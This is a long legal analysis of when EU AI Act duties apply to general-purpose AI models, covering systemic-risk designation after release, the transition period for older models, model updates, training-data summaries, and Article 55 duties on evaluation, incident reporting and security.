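Individual decisions can sometimes be backdated much further than two weeks. Mondaq's *Legality Of Retroactive Commission Decision Under EU Merger Control Rules* (2016) describes the *Odile Jacob* case. The Commission approved the buyer of a set of publishing businesses in July 2004, but the General Court annulled the approval because the trustee who reported on the buyer was not independent. In May 2011, the Commission approved the same buyer again, with effect from July 2004. The Court of Justice upheld this second decision, noting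 that the backdating served general interests, such as filling the legal gap left by the annulment.

This could matter after a successful court challenge. If the General Court annulled the smaller model's designation in 2029 because of a defective hearing, the Commission might adopt a corrected decision and backdate it to 1 February 2027, pointing out that the provider had known since then what the Commission expected. The provider would answer that the backdated approval in *Odile Jacob* protected a completed sale, whereas a backdated designation would create duties for years in which no valid decision existed. The provider's argument seems better, at least against fines for those years.

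### Relying on what the Commission said

A company can claim a legitimate expectation only if an EU institution has given it precise assurances. The larger model's provider has no such assurance, because the Commission told companies in its position to notify. The distilled model's provider can cite the footnotes on notification.

In 2006, the Commission told members of the European Parliament that a Spanish tax rule was not State aid. It later decided that the rule was State aid, but it let companies keep the benefit for purchases made before it published its decision to investigate, because they had been entitled to rely on its earlier statements. The footnotes are similar statements, and the Commission published them specifically to help providers comply.

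The Commission would reply that it called the Guidelines non-binding and said that every case needs its own assessment. *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) weakens that reply, because the Court of Justice held there that an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct may not depart from them without a good reason. However, the footnotes deal with notification and do not say that Article 55 applies only above the compute threshold. They therefore give the provider a good defence against a fine for not notifying, but a weaker one against the claim that it should have assessed the model's risks.

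### Applying new duties to an old release

The smaller model's provider might still object that it released its model under one set of rules and now has to follow another. EU law generally allows such a change. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court of Justice explained that a new rule does not apply to legal situations that have become definitive under the old law, but does apply to their future effects. The principle covers new legislation, but the same reasoning fits a decision that changes a model's status, because supplying a model in 2027 is a future effect of releasing it in 2026.

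*Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002) illustrates this for a continuing relationship. A Polish language assistant at a German university had signed a fixed-term contract before an agreement between the European Communities and Poland banned discrimination in working conditions. The Court applied the ban to the rest of the contract from the day the agreement entered into force. It also repeated that substantive rules apply to situations from before their entry into force only if this clearly follows from their wording, aims or structure. Nothing in Article 52(4) clearly supports such retroactive effect, which is another reason not to backdate an own-initiative designation.

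The *Andersen* case was closer to late designation, because it concerned Danish railway subsidies that the government had not notified. The EU had changed the rules before the Commission decided on the subsidies in February 2010. According to European Law Blog's *Case C-303/13 P European Commission v Jørgen Andersen* (2015), the Commission applied the new regulation, partly because new rules govern the future effects of older situations. Woll, in *Commission v Andersen*, explains that the Court applied the law in force when the government made each payment, rather than the law at the time of the contract or the decision, so only the later payments came under the new regulation. A court could divide the life of an AI model in the same way and apply to each period the duties in force at the time.

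Duties that start late are less effective when anyone can already download the model. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a candidate for designation that designs proteins and whose smallest version is free to download. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, and they note that Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences. They would like the developer to restrict access. But if the Commission designated the model in 2027, the new duties could not retrieve the copies people have downloaded since 2024.

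Qureshi and her co-authors put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. They attribute this total to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but that seems to be a mistake. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for that version. Their total fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better.

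They also doubt that the Commission would consider ESM3 a general-purpose model, because it does not generate human language. A model becomes general-purpose without any decision, so if the Commission designated a model whose status had been unclear, it would also be saying that the provider had owed the *ordinary* duties of Article 53 all along. For ESM3, the transition rule for older models would reduce the effect.

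### Penalties for the past

Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing someone for an act that was not an offence when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than applied at the time. It refers to criminal offences, but the EU courts have applied the same principle to the Commission's fines in competition cases. They ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the penalty.

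For the larger model, the main difficulty is the period before 2 August 2026. Mätzler calls this a "grace period", which is accurate only for enforcement. The model was on the market for 337 days before its designation, 154 of them before the provision on fines began to apply and 183 after. A published penalty that does not yet apply is a weak basis for punishment under Article 49, though the Commission might argue that fines were foreseeable from the start because the legislators had published the provision in 2024.

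The Commission seems to have avoided the problem. In paragraph 115 of the Guidelines, it says it will use fines against providers that are not fully compliant *on* 2 August 2026. On that approach, it could fine the larger model's provider for continuing to ignore its duties during the last 183 days without punishing the first 154. The same approach works for the missed notification, because the provider could have ended that breach on any day by sending the notice.

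Article 49 also helps the distilled model's provider, even if a court decided that its duties started in March 2026. The court could accept that the model had belonged to the class since its release and still annul a fine for the months before anyone could reasonably have known this. The Act has a similar safeguard, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

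### No time to prepare

Article 52 gives a provider no time to adapt after a designation. The smaller model's provider would therefore have to comply with Article 55 on 1 February 2027, though it had no such duties the day before. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives very large online platforms four months from the day the Commission notifies them of their designation.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) advises that models released after 2 August 2025 must comply "from day one". This is correct for the ordinary duties, and for models already above the compute threshold at release. If the Commission later designates a model on its own initiative, the extra duties begin on the day the provider learns of the decision.

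The hearing before the decision will usually give the provider at least 10 working days' warning, which is enough time to appoint a responsible team and set up incident reporting, but probably not to run a full set of evaluations. The provider could argue that immediate duties are disproportionate, or that nobody can be required to do the impossible. A court might well agree if the Commission demanded finished evaluations on the first day, but it would be less sympathetic to a provider that had not begun work.

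The Commission could solve this by giving the designation a later effective date. The Act does not expressly allow that, but Article 52(4) lets the Commission decide whether to designate a model, so it can probably also decide when the designation takes effect. It cannot do the same for the larger model, because the Act itself imposed those duties at release. For that model, the Commission could only choose not to fine the provider for a short period after the designation.

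There is some precedent for leniency. When the duties began to apply in August 2025, the European Commission invited providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" for companies that had never released a systemic-risk model before. The smaller model's provider would be in much the same position in February 2027, so it would have good reason to ask for the same treatment.

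## How are models released before August 2025 treated?

For models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, Article 111(3) gives providers two extra years. They must take the "necessary steps" to meet their obligations by 2 August 2027. Only the first supply in the Union counts, so a model released in the United States in 2024 and brought to Europe in September 2025 gets no extra time. The deadline is the same for small models and the most powerful ones.

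This rule only postpones the obligations, although lawyers often call it grandfathering. Article 111(2) goes further for high-risk AI *systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. If such a system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Without such a change, it can stay outside those rules permanently, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

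The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left Article 111(3) unchanged, as the European Union's *Article 111* page confirms, but it added an earlier deadline for some products built on older models. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires AI-generated content to be marked in a machine-readable format. A chat assistant from 2024 must already mark its output, but the provider of its underlying model has until August 2027 to comply with Chapter V.

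### What are the "necessary steps"?

Many lawyers read Article 111(3) as imposing no duty before the deadline. DLA Piper (2025) calls it a "two-year grace period", and Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that older models are not subject to the requirements until 2 August 2027.

However, the article says that providers "shall take" steps, which could mean that they must make progress before the 2027 deadline. On this reading, a company that did nothing until July 2027 would already be in breach. The European Commission leaves the question open in paragraph 110 of the Guidelines. It promises that the AI Office will support providers in taking the necessary steps, and it acknowledges that they may face difficulties in the months after August 2025. The Commission therefore assumes that providers will start early, but it does not say that they must.

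The grace-period reading is stronger. The legislators used almost the same words in Article 111(4), where providers had little more than four months, and in the rule for public authorities in Article 111(2). In both places the words seem to be an ordinary way of setting a deadline. The Act also has no interim targets, so it would be hard to fine a provider for having made too little progress by, say, January 2026.

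A comparison with EU directives suggests one limit. Member states must write a directive into national law by a fixed date. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the Court of Justice held that they do not have to do so early, but must not take measures in the meantime that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires. That duty comes from the member states' obligation of loyalty to the Union, which companies do not have in the same form. Still, a court would probably have little sympathy for a provider that could not describe its training data in 2027 because it had deleted the records in 2026.

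The provider must comply by 2 August 2027 under either reading, so the provider of a systemic-risk model has to plan and run its first evaluations before then.

### Does the provider have to notify the Commission now?

The two-week notification duty is probably also postponed for providers of older models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without exceptions, and notification under Article 52(1) is one of those obligations.

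The Guidelines also suggest that providers need not notify the European Commission of models released before 2 August 2025. In paragraph 115, the Commission expects notice within two weeks after that date from providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model, but only if they intended to release it after that date. The Commission's timeline, as given in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, also mentions the duty to notify in connection with newer models. The Commission could easily have asked for notice of models already on sale in either place, but it did not.

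The Commission could still argue that notification is different from the other duties. It takes little effort and requires no change to the model, and the Commission needs it to keep a complete public list of systemic-risk models. It might even be the first of the "necessary steps". These are good reasons for a provider to notify voluntarily, but the text makes no exception for notification.

If the duty is postponed, the exact deadline is uncertain. By analogy with paragraph 115, a provider would have two weeks from the day the obligations start to apply to it, until 16 August 2027. But Article 111(3) requires compliance *by* 2 August 2027, so notifying before then is safer.

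Some providers may want to notify the Commission as late as possible, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the compute threshold but came out in July 2024, so by August 2027 it will presumably be far behind the frontier. But the Commission has no deadline for its answer, so a provider that wants a decision before the extra duties start should notify well before the summer of 2027.

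### Can the Commission designate an older model before August 2027?

According to paragraph 107 of the Guidelines, the European Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025, and the Act does not limit this power to newer models. Article 111(3) postpones providers' obligations but does not delay the Commission's power to take these decisions.

The Commission would have to act on its own initiative, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It could hardly designate the model for failure to notify, because the provider's notice is not due until August 2027.

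It is less clear when the extra duties of Article 55 would start. Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 after training it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and learns on 1 March 2027 that the Commission has designated the model. Under paragraph 46 of the Guidelines, the duties start that day, with no exception for older models. The Commission could add that a designation follows an individual assessment and a hearing, so the provider has had a warning that Article 111(3) does not require. A designation with no immediate duties might also seem pointless.

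The company's argument that it can wait until 2 August 2027 is the stronger one. The transition rule depends only on when the model was placed on the market, and a designation cannot override the rule because it is set out in an article of the Act. The duties of Article 55 are clearly "obligations laid down in this Regulation". In paragraph 109, the European Commission says that the rule covers older models throughout their lifecycle, which includes everything the provider does with them after release.

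Immediate duties would also, oddly, require the company with the smaller model to comply five months before a competitor that released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same month. The competitor would have until August 2027 because its model entered the class automatically, even though the smaller model entered only through a special Commission decision.

An early designation would still be useful, because the model would appear on the public list and businesses that use it would know that stricter rules were coming. The company would have to sue by 11 May 2027, before the duties began, if it wanted to challenge the designation in court. From 1 September, it could ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

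If an older model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission might not have to wait for the provider's duties to start. Article 93 lets it demand risk-reduction measures when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article's wording does not require the provider to have breached a duty. A provider could object that such a demand takes away the time Article 111(3) gives it, and no court has considered that objection.

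### Models withdrawn before the deadline

A provider might retire its old model in the EU in June 2027 instead of documenting and testing it. Article 111(3) does not expressly exempt the provider in that case, since the model has still "been placed on the market before 2 August 2025". But most of the duties make sense only for a model that someone can use. If the provider ran the model on its own servers and has shut it down, there are no customers to inform and very little risk to assess.

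The public summary of training content is a harder case, because copyright holders may still want to know whether the provider used their work. They could argue that the provider owes a summary for every model it ever placed on the market. The provider would answer that its duty was not yet due when it withdrew the model, and that Article 111(3) requires it to bring models into compliance, not to document models that no longer exist. That answer seems right, although the Guidelines do not address the question.

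Withdrawal is less effective for a model that people have downloaded. The provider can remove the files from its website, but businesses may keep running their copies for years. In paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's "use" as part of its lifecycle, along with its development and market availability. The Commission could therefore argue that the Article 55 duties still apply while copies remain in use. The provider would reply that it cannot control those copies. A court might limit the duties to what the provider can still do, such as warning users about a newly discovered danger.

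### Designation after the deadline

From 2 August 2027, models released before August 2025 no longer have a special status. If the Commission designates one on its own initiative in November 2027, for example, the provider will already owe the ordinary duties of Article 53. The extra duties for models with systemic risk will start when the provider learns of the decision, without another two-year grace period.

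The Commission may designate an older model above 10^25 FLOP because its provider missed the notification deadline. Under paragraph 46 of the Guidelines, the extra duties then date back to when the model met the capability condition. For a model trained in 2024, that would be before the duties existed. Article 111(3) has to take precedence here, so the duties can go back no further than 2 August 2027.

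### Can an update keep the later deadline?

The Commission regards everything a provider does with a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Together with paragraph 109, this would let a provider release a much-improved version in 2026 or 2027 and still have until August 2027 to comply, as long as the new version is built from the old pre-training run.

Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) cautiously draws this conclusion, saying the Guidelines "lend weight" to the argument that an updated model keeps the benefit of the transition rule. The law firm recommends a holistic assessment where the situation is unclear. It also notes that the Commission's earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original provider as well, so a provider that used more than a third of the original training computation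 on modifications would have created a distinct model. The final Guidelines apply that test only to other companies.

Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in November 2024. It then uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model to reason and use tools, and releases the updated version in October 2026. The update used 83% as much computation as the original training and brought the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, this is still the November 2024 model, so the provider has until August 2027 to comply with both Article 53 and Article 55.

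If another company had done the same training on the same model, it would have become the provider of the modified version. As Clifford Chance reads the Guidelines, the rules should apply to that version from its release. Two companies could therefore sell practically identical models on the same day, and only the company that did not build the original would have to comply immediately.

Simmons & Simmons had argued against such a difference a few weeks before the Commission published the Guidelines. The firm wanted every modified version of an older model to share the later deadline, whoever made it. One reason was that a company cannot explain its changes to a model's architecture very well if the original provider does not yet have to document that architecture. The firm also warned that customers could be sued over a minor adjustment while the original provider was still protected. The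 one-third test addresses minor adjustments, but the missing documentation remains a problem for companies that make large ones.

#### Why updates matter more than they used to

When the legislators negotiated the Act, pre-training accounted for nearly all of a language model's training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, the later training that shapes how the model answers. Around September 2024, they found ways to use far more post-training computation effectively. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques can give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. A provider can therefore greatly improve an old model without a new pre-training run, the one step that, in the Commission's view, creates a new model.

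That step is also poorly defined, because the European Commission gives no minimum number of tokens or FLOP for a large pre-training run. If a provider trains its 2024 model on another 10 trillion tokens of general text, the provider could call this further development, while a critic could call it a second large pre-training run because it also builds general capabilities from a large amount of data.

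#### Would a court accept the Commission's reading?

The text of Article 111 offers some support for the view that changing a model does not end its transition period. Under paragraph 2, significant design changes bring older high-risk systems under the Act. Paragraph 3, which covers older general-purpose models, has no such condition. However, paragraph 2 needs one because its exemption would otherwise be permanent, whereas the extra time in paragraph 3 runs out anyway.

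The purpose of the rule favours a narrower reading. Providers needed more time because they had trained their models before the obligations applied, often without keeping the right records. That reason does not apply to training that a company planned and carried out in 2026. EU product law also recognises that a changed product can become a new one. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product rules, says this can happen when someone modifies a product's original performance, purpose or type. Clifford Chance notes that the Commission's examples of placing on the market must be read in light of that guide.

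A court would probably accept the Commission's reading for ordinary updates, since a new deadline for every minor version would be unworkable. It might well reject that reading for an update like the one in the example, which nearly doubles the computation and moves the model into the systemic-risk class. Until a court rules, the Commission could hardly fine a provider for following the Guidelines. But the Guidelines do not bind copyright holders or competitors, who could argue for the narrower reading in a national court.

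A provider that treats an update as part of the old model to get the later deadline must also count the computation used for both towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### The debate over GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for new models began to apply. Outside observers disagreed about whether it used a new pre-training run or the one behind GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, and they had little evidence to settle the question. Under the Commission's interpretation, reusing the older run could give OpenAI two more years to comply.

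The campaign group Open Future treated GPT-5 as a new model. In December 2025, its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 series without proper summaries of their training data. Gemini 3 had come out in November, and the Mistral models the week before the criticism was published. All three companies had published short descriptions, but Open Future found that these did not remotely match the Commission's template. It assumed that the duty to publish a summary applied and did not discuss whether any of the models was built on an older training run.

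Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under immediate obligations. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published training data summaries. They presumed that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement, and did not suggest that the companies were relying on Article 111(3).

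OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 30 July, shortly before enforcement began, states that the company placed GPT-5.2 on the Union market on 11 December 2025 and did not make it by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. OpenAI also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for a model it placed on the market on 23 April 2026, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which state that it did not make either model this way.

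By making these statements, OpenAI effectively gives up any claim to the 2027 deadline for the three models. It also adopts the Commission's idea of a lifecycle, since each summary covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The statements suggest, but do not prove, that OpenAI carried out a new large pre-training run for each model, because it is hard to see how else a model could avoid being a modification of an earlier one. None of the three summaries covers GPT-5 itself.

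Other providers divide their models differently. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found that Google had published single summaries for broad model families, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate ones for models within a family, often with different dates for when they were placed on the market. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL says one summary might be enough if Luna is the base model for Sol, but it plans to treat such models as separate in future.

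AIAL's total of 20 missing summaries leaves out models whose deadline is in 2027. Any such count depends on knowing which products are new models, and outsiders currently have to rely mostly on what the provider says. The Commission, however, can ask the provider which pre-training run a product came from and request the records.

### No general duty to retrain old models

Some providers can no longer reconstruct how they trained their older models. In paragraph 111 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that they do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data (remove the influence of particular training material) in certain circumstances:

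- it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available; or
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify these cases in its copyright policy and its training summary. Clifford Chance finds similar leeway in the template for the summary, where the provider lists the most relevant internet domains from which it collected data, meaning the top 10% by volume. A company that deleted its crawling records in 2023 would have to say that it no longer has the list and explain why it cannot recreate one.

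The concession is poorly suited to models that are later updated. A provider that trained a model in 2024 and trained it further in 2026 may have lost its records of the first round of training, but it knew about the template when it collected data for the second. Since the Commission refers to "actions performed in the past", the provider should have to describe the newer data in full, even if both rounds belong to the same model.

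The concession also seems to be about copyright and transparency, because a provider that uses it has to say so in its copyright policy and training summary. If an older systemic-risk model gave detailed help with biological weapons, and only more training could effectively stop it, the provider could quote the words "not required to conduct retraining". But the Commission is unlikely to have meant to weaken the duty to reduce systemic risks in a paragraph about missing records.

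The Guidelines concern only the AI Act, so the concession does not protect providers under other laws. A court that finds copyright infringement, for example, can still order any remedy copyright law allows.

### Four older models and their dates

The models in this table are hypothetical. The dates follow the readings that seem strongest, and the last column shows where a provider might disagree with the Commission or a third party.

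| Model | Ordinary duties (Article 53) | Extra duties (Article 55) | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released March 2024, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, not updated | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | Whether notice is due by 2 or 16 August 2027, or was due in 2025 |
| Released May 2025, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP; provider learns of its designation on 1 March 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | Whether the extra duties start on 1 March 2027 |
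| Released November 2024, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP; provider's update of October 2026 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | Whether the update is a new model, with both sets of duties from October 2026 |
| Released February 2025, trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP; provider learns of its designation on 1 November 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 1 November 2027 | None about the dates |

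## What must a provider do for a model that is already in use?

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It makes no exception for models already in use. A provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk after release can still do most of this, but it can no longer test the model before customers get access. If it has published the weights (the model's trained parameters), it also cannot secure or recall the copies.

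The Act states these duties in a few lines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments for providers that sign the Code. The chapter is written mainly for new releases, so some of its steps do not fit a model that has been on the market for a year.

### Evaluating the model

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. *Recital 114* (European Commission) calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A model designated after release is already past that point, but "in particular" implies that evaluations matter at other times too.

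Testers can examine a released model at least as well as a new one. Samwald and colleagues want testers to be as skilled as people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to it. Before release, a provider has to guess which tools and software customers will use. A year after release, the provider can test the model inside real products and try the methods users have found for getting around its safeguards.

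A model's past behaviour is harder to establish than its current behaviour. If the provider kept the weights of the version it first released, it can test that version now. Otherwise it has only old test results and any remaining logs. This difficulty matters most to a provider that failed to notify the Commission, because it should have evaluated the model from the start.

A late evaluation also cannot keep a dangerous model away from the public in the first place.

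### Assessing and reducing the risks

The duty to assess and mitigate covers systemic risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use. Under the Code, every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks; and
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

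The provider must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists the number of business users and end users among the possible sources of risk, which is especially relevant to a model designated for its reach.

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and compares the result with limits it has set itself. These limits are usually tiers of capability, such as the ability to guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure. A provider that sets its tiers after release may already know how its model performs, so it could place the limit just above the model's current level. The Code requires the provider to justify the tiers and add a safety margin, and the AI Office would have good reason to read that justification closely.

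After release, a provider can still reduce risk by filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, or limiting some functions to vetted users. It cannot filter the original training data without retraining the model, and the Commission's concession on retraining older models probably does not help the provider here.

#### Must the provider suspend the model during the assessment?

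Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories continue to supply a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this measure would require a provider that has never assessed these risks to stop supplying its model the day it learns of the designation. The Code's precautionary principle gives this reading some support.

Article 55 does not prohibit a provider from supplying a model while assessing it. A sudden suspension would also harm the businesses that depend on the model, and their dependence may be the reason it was designated. If the model is dangerous, the Commission has a separate power to order it restricted or recalled. The better reading is that the provider should reach a provisional view within days, based on quick automated tests and what it knows about actual use. If either indicates a serious danger, the provider should restrict the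 model immediately. Otherwise, it should keep the model available while it completes the full assessment.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

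| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. None of these periods depends on the release date, so they work equally well for a model designated after release.

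A provider may learn of an earlier incident only after the designation. Suppose someone dies in January 2027, the provider learns of its designation on 1 February, and in March the police tell it that the victim had followed the model's advice. The provider should report the death within 10 days of hearing from the police, because the reporting duty applied when it received that information, even if it had no reporting duty in January.

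The incident report must explain the chain of events, but Samwald and colleagues warn that the information needed "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident. They therefore want record-keeping in place beforehand. A provider facing designation should review its deletion schedules as soon as the Commission sends its preliminary views, and keep relevant logs as far as data protection law allows.

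### Keeping the model secure

Providers must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code, they must defend against at least a team of about ten professional hackers who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They must also guard against insider threats, including the model copying itself elsewhere. The measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every device and location that holds the model's weights.

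A company can introduce most of these measures after release, although it may struggle to compile the register. If it has given copies of the weights to contractors, cloud services or large customers, it must trace them through contracts and transfer records. It cannot undo an earlier theft, because stolen weights keep working.

Signatories do not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model if anyone can download a more capable one. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This could exempt many late-designated models, especially those the Commission designates years after release because of their reach. But Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, so the provider should still protect the service itself. An attacker who altered a model used by 40,000 businesses could do great damage even if the model was mediocre.

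### The framework and the model report

The European Commission confirms that a provider can sign the Code at any time, so a newly designated provider can still join. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released prominent models with public weights, are not on the list. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission by other means that they comply, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

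The Code requires two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company and sets out when it tests its models, which risks it accepts and who is responsible. The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. It contains:

- a description of the model and its uses;
- the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
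- the safeguards and their limits; and
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable.

A provider that already has another systemic-risk model will have a framework and can add the designated model to it. A first-time provider could start from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the research organisation METR based mainly on the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for allocating responsibilities. Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail in their Model Reports.

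#### Deadlines that have already passed

The table applies the Code's deadlines to the smaller model from the earlier example. Its provider released it on 1 March 2026 and learned on 1 February 2027 that the Commission, on its own initiative, had designated it.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Effect for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before placing on the market | The provider never had to notify, and the second date was 15 February 2026 |
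| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | Works unchanged |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months from placing on the market | First review due on 1 March 2027 |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before placing on the market, and again when certain changes occur | The first date has passed |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By placing on the market | The date has passed |
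| Update the Model Report | Every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions | Can start only once a first report exists |

The Code sets no deadline that runs from designation. The provider could not have met the deadlines that passed in 2026, since it had no extra duties then, but it must surely still write a framework and a report at some point.

The natural solution for the framework is to count the four weeks from the day the provider learns of the designation, so that they end on 1 March 2027. Under the Code's wording, the first annual review would fall on the same day, so the 12 months for that review should also run from the designation or from the approval of the framework.

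The Model Report is harder to finish on time. Signatories can submit it up to 15 business days late if they are acting in good faith and send an interim version. But the Code offers this extension to help them bring a model to market, and 15 business days would be too short anyway, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 appropriate for most evaluations. If the provider also needs outside evaluators, it might first run a public call for another 20 business days. If the call started on 1 February, it would end on 26 February, and the tests would end around the end of March.

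A full report in April would therefore be reasonable, with an interim report by 1 March explaining why the provider has kept the model available. This timetable fits the Code's rule on later updates, which providers should complete within a "reasonable amount of time". It would not postpone the duties of Article 55, but a provider that agreed it with the AI Office would be well placed to show that it acted diligently.

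The larger model's provider has a much weaker claim to extra time. If it had signed the Code and notified the Commission on 15 September 2025, its framework would have been due on 13 October 2025 and its Model Report by 1 March 2026. It cannot get new deadlines by having failed to notify.

The Code works better when training after release takes a model over the compute threshold. In the worked example on notification, the company had to notify by 15 September 2026 of an update it would train in October. It could approve its framework by 13 October and hold back the update until it had completed the full assessment. Meanwhile, customers could keep using the earlier version.

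#### Outside evaluators

Recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code is stricter, requiring signatories to also use independent external evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

A late-designated model might qualify for the second exception, which compares it with an older reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The late-designated model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and must not pose materially different risks. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually have to choose one of its own.

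The exception suits a model that resembles an older one from the same company. It fits less well when the Commission designated the model because far more businesses use it. Wider use can increase the risk even when the benchmark results are identical.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. The European Commission has said it will take the still-developing market for external evaluators into account during enforcement.

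### What an open-source provider loses

Providers of qualifying open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or (if they are outside the EU) appoint a representative in the Union. Designation ends all three exemptions. The European Commission's *Article 53* page confirms that the open-source exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", and Article 54(6) excludes these models from the exemption on representatives. Providers of open-source models already had to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content before designation.

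The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computation and energy use. A provider that kept good records can write it in a few weeks. Otherwise, the provider must reconstruct the history from old code, invoices and its engineers' memories. It may estimate energy use from the amount of computation. The European Commission also accepts that a signatory may lack critical information, but the signatory must then record what is missing.

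Providers of systemic-risk models must also document evaluations and adversarial testing. According to the copy of the Code's Transparency chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories meet this requirement through Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter.

The information for downstream companies covers the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. According to the European Commission, the provider must make this information available without waiting to be asked. An open-source provider often does not know who its users are, so publishing it next to the download is probably enough.

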